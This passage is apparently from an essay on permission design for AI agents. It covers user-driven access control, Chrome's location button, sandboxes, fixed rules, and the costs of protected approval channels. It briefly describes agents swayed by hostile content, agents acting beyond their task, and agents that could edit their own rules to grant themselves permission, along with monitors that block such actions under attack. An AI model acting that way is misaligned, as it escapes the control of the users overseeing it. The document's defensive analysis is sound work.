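The main alternative to a better prompt is to have no prompt. *How to Ask for Permission* (2012) argued that platform designers should choose a suitable way of granting each permission, and expected this to reduce the number of warnings and people's habit of ignoring them. In the same year, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, worked out one such method in detail. They observed that people already show what they want to allow by what they do. Someone who presses a camera button wants a photo, so the system can treat that press as the permission, as long as the button really belongs to the system:

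1. An app reserves a space in its window and asks the system for a camera button.
2. A trusted program that controls the camera draws the button there. The app can't alter it.
3. The user presses the button, and the kernel delivers the press to the trusted program.
4. The trusted program takes one photo and gives it to the app, which never gets control of the camera.

File pickers often work in the same way. An app that has no access to the user's documents asks the system to open a picker, and receives only the file the user selects. The user gives permission by selecting the file, without seeing a separate permission prompt.

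Roesner and colleagues examined 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Their design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 Chrome flaws and 25 of the 26 Firefox flaws that concerned access to resources such as the user's files, location or camera. In 100 popular Android apps, 62% of the uses of such resources they observed directly followed a user action, and only five apps really needed permanent access. Most of the 186 people surveyed thought that an app shouldn't be able to use such a resource before they had pressed the relevant button. The apps and browsers are from 2011 or earlier, and the figures for flaws come from analysing bug reports, not from attacking the prototype.

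Chrome now has a simpler version. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes a location button that a site can include in its page but the browser draws. If the site doesn't yet have permission, a click brings up the browser's own prompt. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* argues that the two together capture the user's intention better and prevent manipulation. In trials of an earlier, more general button, the property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful location requests, and Zoom had 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors. These figures show that people could more easily turn on a feature they wanted, but not whether fewer people gave permission by mistake.

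Both designs depend on protecting how the button is drawn. Roesner and colleagues' system activates a button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and the kernel draws the pointer over it. Chrome requires readable contrast, forbids transparency, and limits the button's size and how far a site can distort it. Without such rules, a site could disguise the location button as something else, and the user's click would show consent no better than a hijacked click on a prompt. Roesner and colleagues point out that some tricks would still work, such as a game of noughts and crosses that uses location buttons as the noughts.

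Agents create a further difficulty because people use them to avoid acting themselves, so nearly everything an agent does happens in the background. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that apps may not need a separate dialog for a resource they use mostly in response to the user, but that background use needs its own authorisation, perhaps when the app starts.

The user would therefore most naturally act when handing over the task. Someone who wants the weekly report sent could choose the file and the manager's name in a trusted picker, which would have to ignore the agent's clicks. The software guarding the mail account would then let the agent send that file to that person once. No approval prompt would appear, and an attempt to blind-copy a stranger would fail. The user would also choose before the agent had read anything hostile, which leaves less opportunity for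 persuasion.

This seems better than a prompt for any task whose limits the user knows at the start. It doesn't work for "answer my email", because the user can't pick the recipients in advance.

### Sandboxes and fixed rules

A sandbox limits damage without prompting the user. In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) admits to usually pressing approve and complains that desktop systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few stored keys. Alpert would rather run agents in virtual machines, or in a browser that lets the user choose which sites they can reach. But sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

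Fixed rules can be very effective where software can check them. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions automatically. In 120 runs under attack, the number with a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another, and the agents completed only slightly fewer ordinary tasks. Human reviewers did not do as well with any of the four displays, though the two tests used different cases. The monitor also had a complete and reliable record of what the agent had done, which real products may lack.

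It is difficult to get people to commit to rules in advance, and those who are reluctant to do so gain little from a policy. In a third group in Yan's study, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they applied to. Overall, the group's rules and decisions blocked about 40% of actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything as it came up. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is not fully randomized.

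Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed research systems that let users set an agent's permissions. None combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

A fixed rule can settle whether files may leave the company, but not whether a particular new customer should get a particular report. Fixed rules also still need a protected channel, because an agent that can edit the rules, or answer the prompt to change them, can give itself permission. However, rules can let users make protected decisions less often, when they are more likely to be paying attention.

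### What a protected channel costs

Poor accessibility is the most serious drawback, because a channel that rejects all synthetic input locks out people who use software to press buttons. Roesner and colleagues' design suggests a partial solution, which is to have the kernel recognise certain key combinations or voice commands as granting permission. Someone who can't use their hands could then approve an action by voice without an ordinary program relaying the answer. But the platform would have to build in every method that people need, and someone who depends on another company's tool would have to wait until the platform added a method they could use.

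A person using an office computer from home can't press a physical button on it, and an agent may control the same remote connection. Sending the approval request to the person's phone avoids both problems, but work then stops when the phone is lost or out of battery, and the employer has to provide phones or rely on employees' own.

Any prompt is a drawback when an agent works unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent approvals prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them only when necessary. The engineer goes back to reviewing the agent's work when it affects other teams, which is close to the distinction between ordinary and consequential actions. An agent working overnight could likewise hold an email to a customer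 for approval in the morning and continue with its other tasks. Waiting would work poorly for an agent that has to handle a server failure at 3 a.m. That agent would need permission in advance for a few specific repairs.

A trusted path depends on whoever owns the platform, which is the drawback users are least likely to notice. In Roesner and colleagues' design, the operating system's maker must endorse each trusted program that grants access. Chrome tested a general permission button from version 126 to version 143, then replaced it with more specialised ones after comments from Apple and Mozilla. MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;* still labels the new geolocation element experimental. An independent agent maker can't draw above the line of death or on a secure desktop, so it would have to use whatever prompt Google or Microsoft provided, and both companies have their own agents to promote.

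In *AUDACIOUS* (2016), Ringer, Grossman and Roesner later pursued user-driven access control without modifying the operating system. A gateway on a separate computer, like the one Kodathala and colleagues built, also avoids waiting for the platform owners. A company could run one without much trouble, but few people will set up a second computer to approve their own email.
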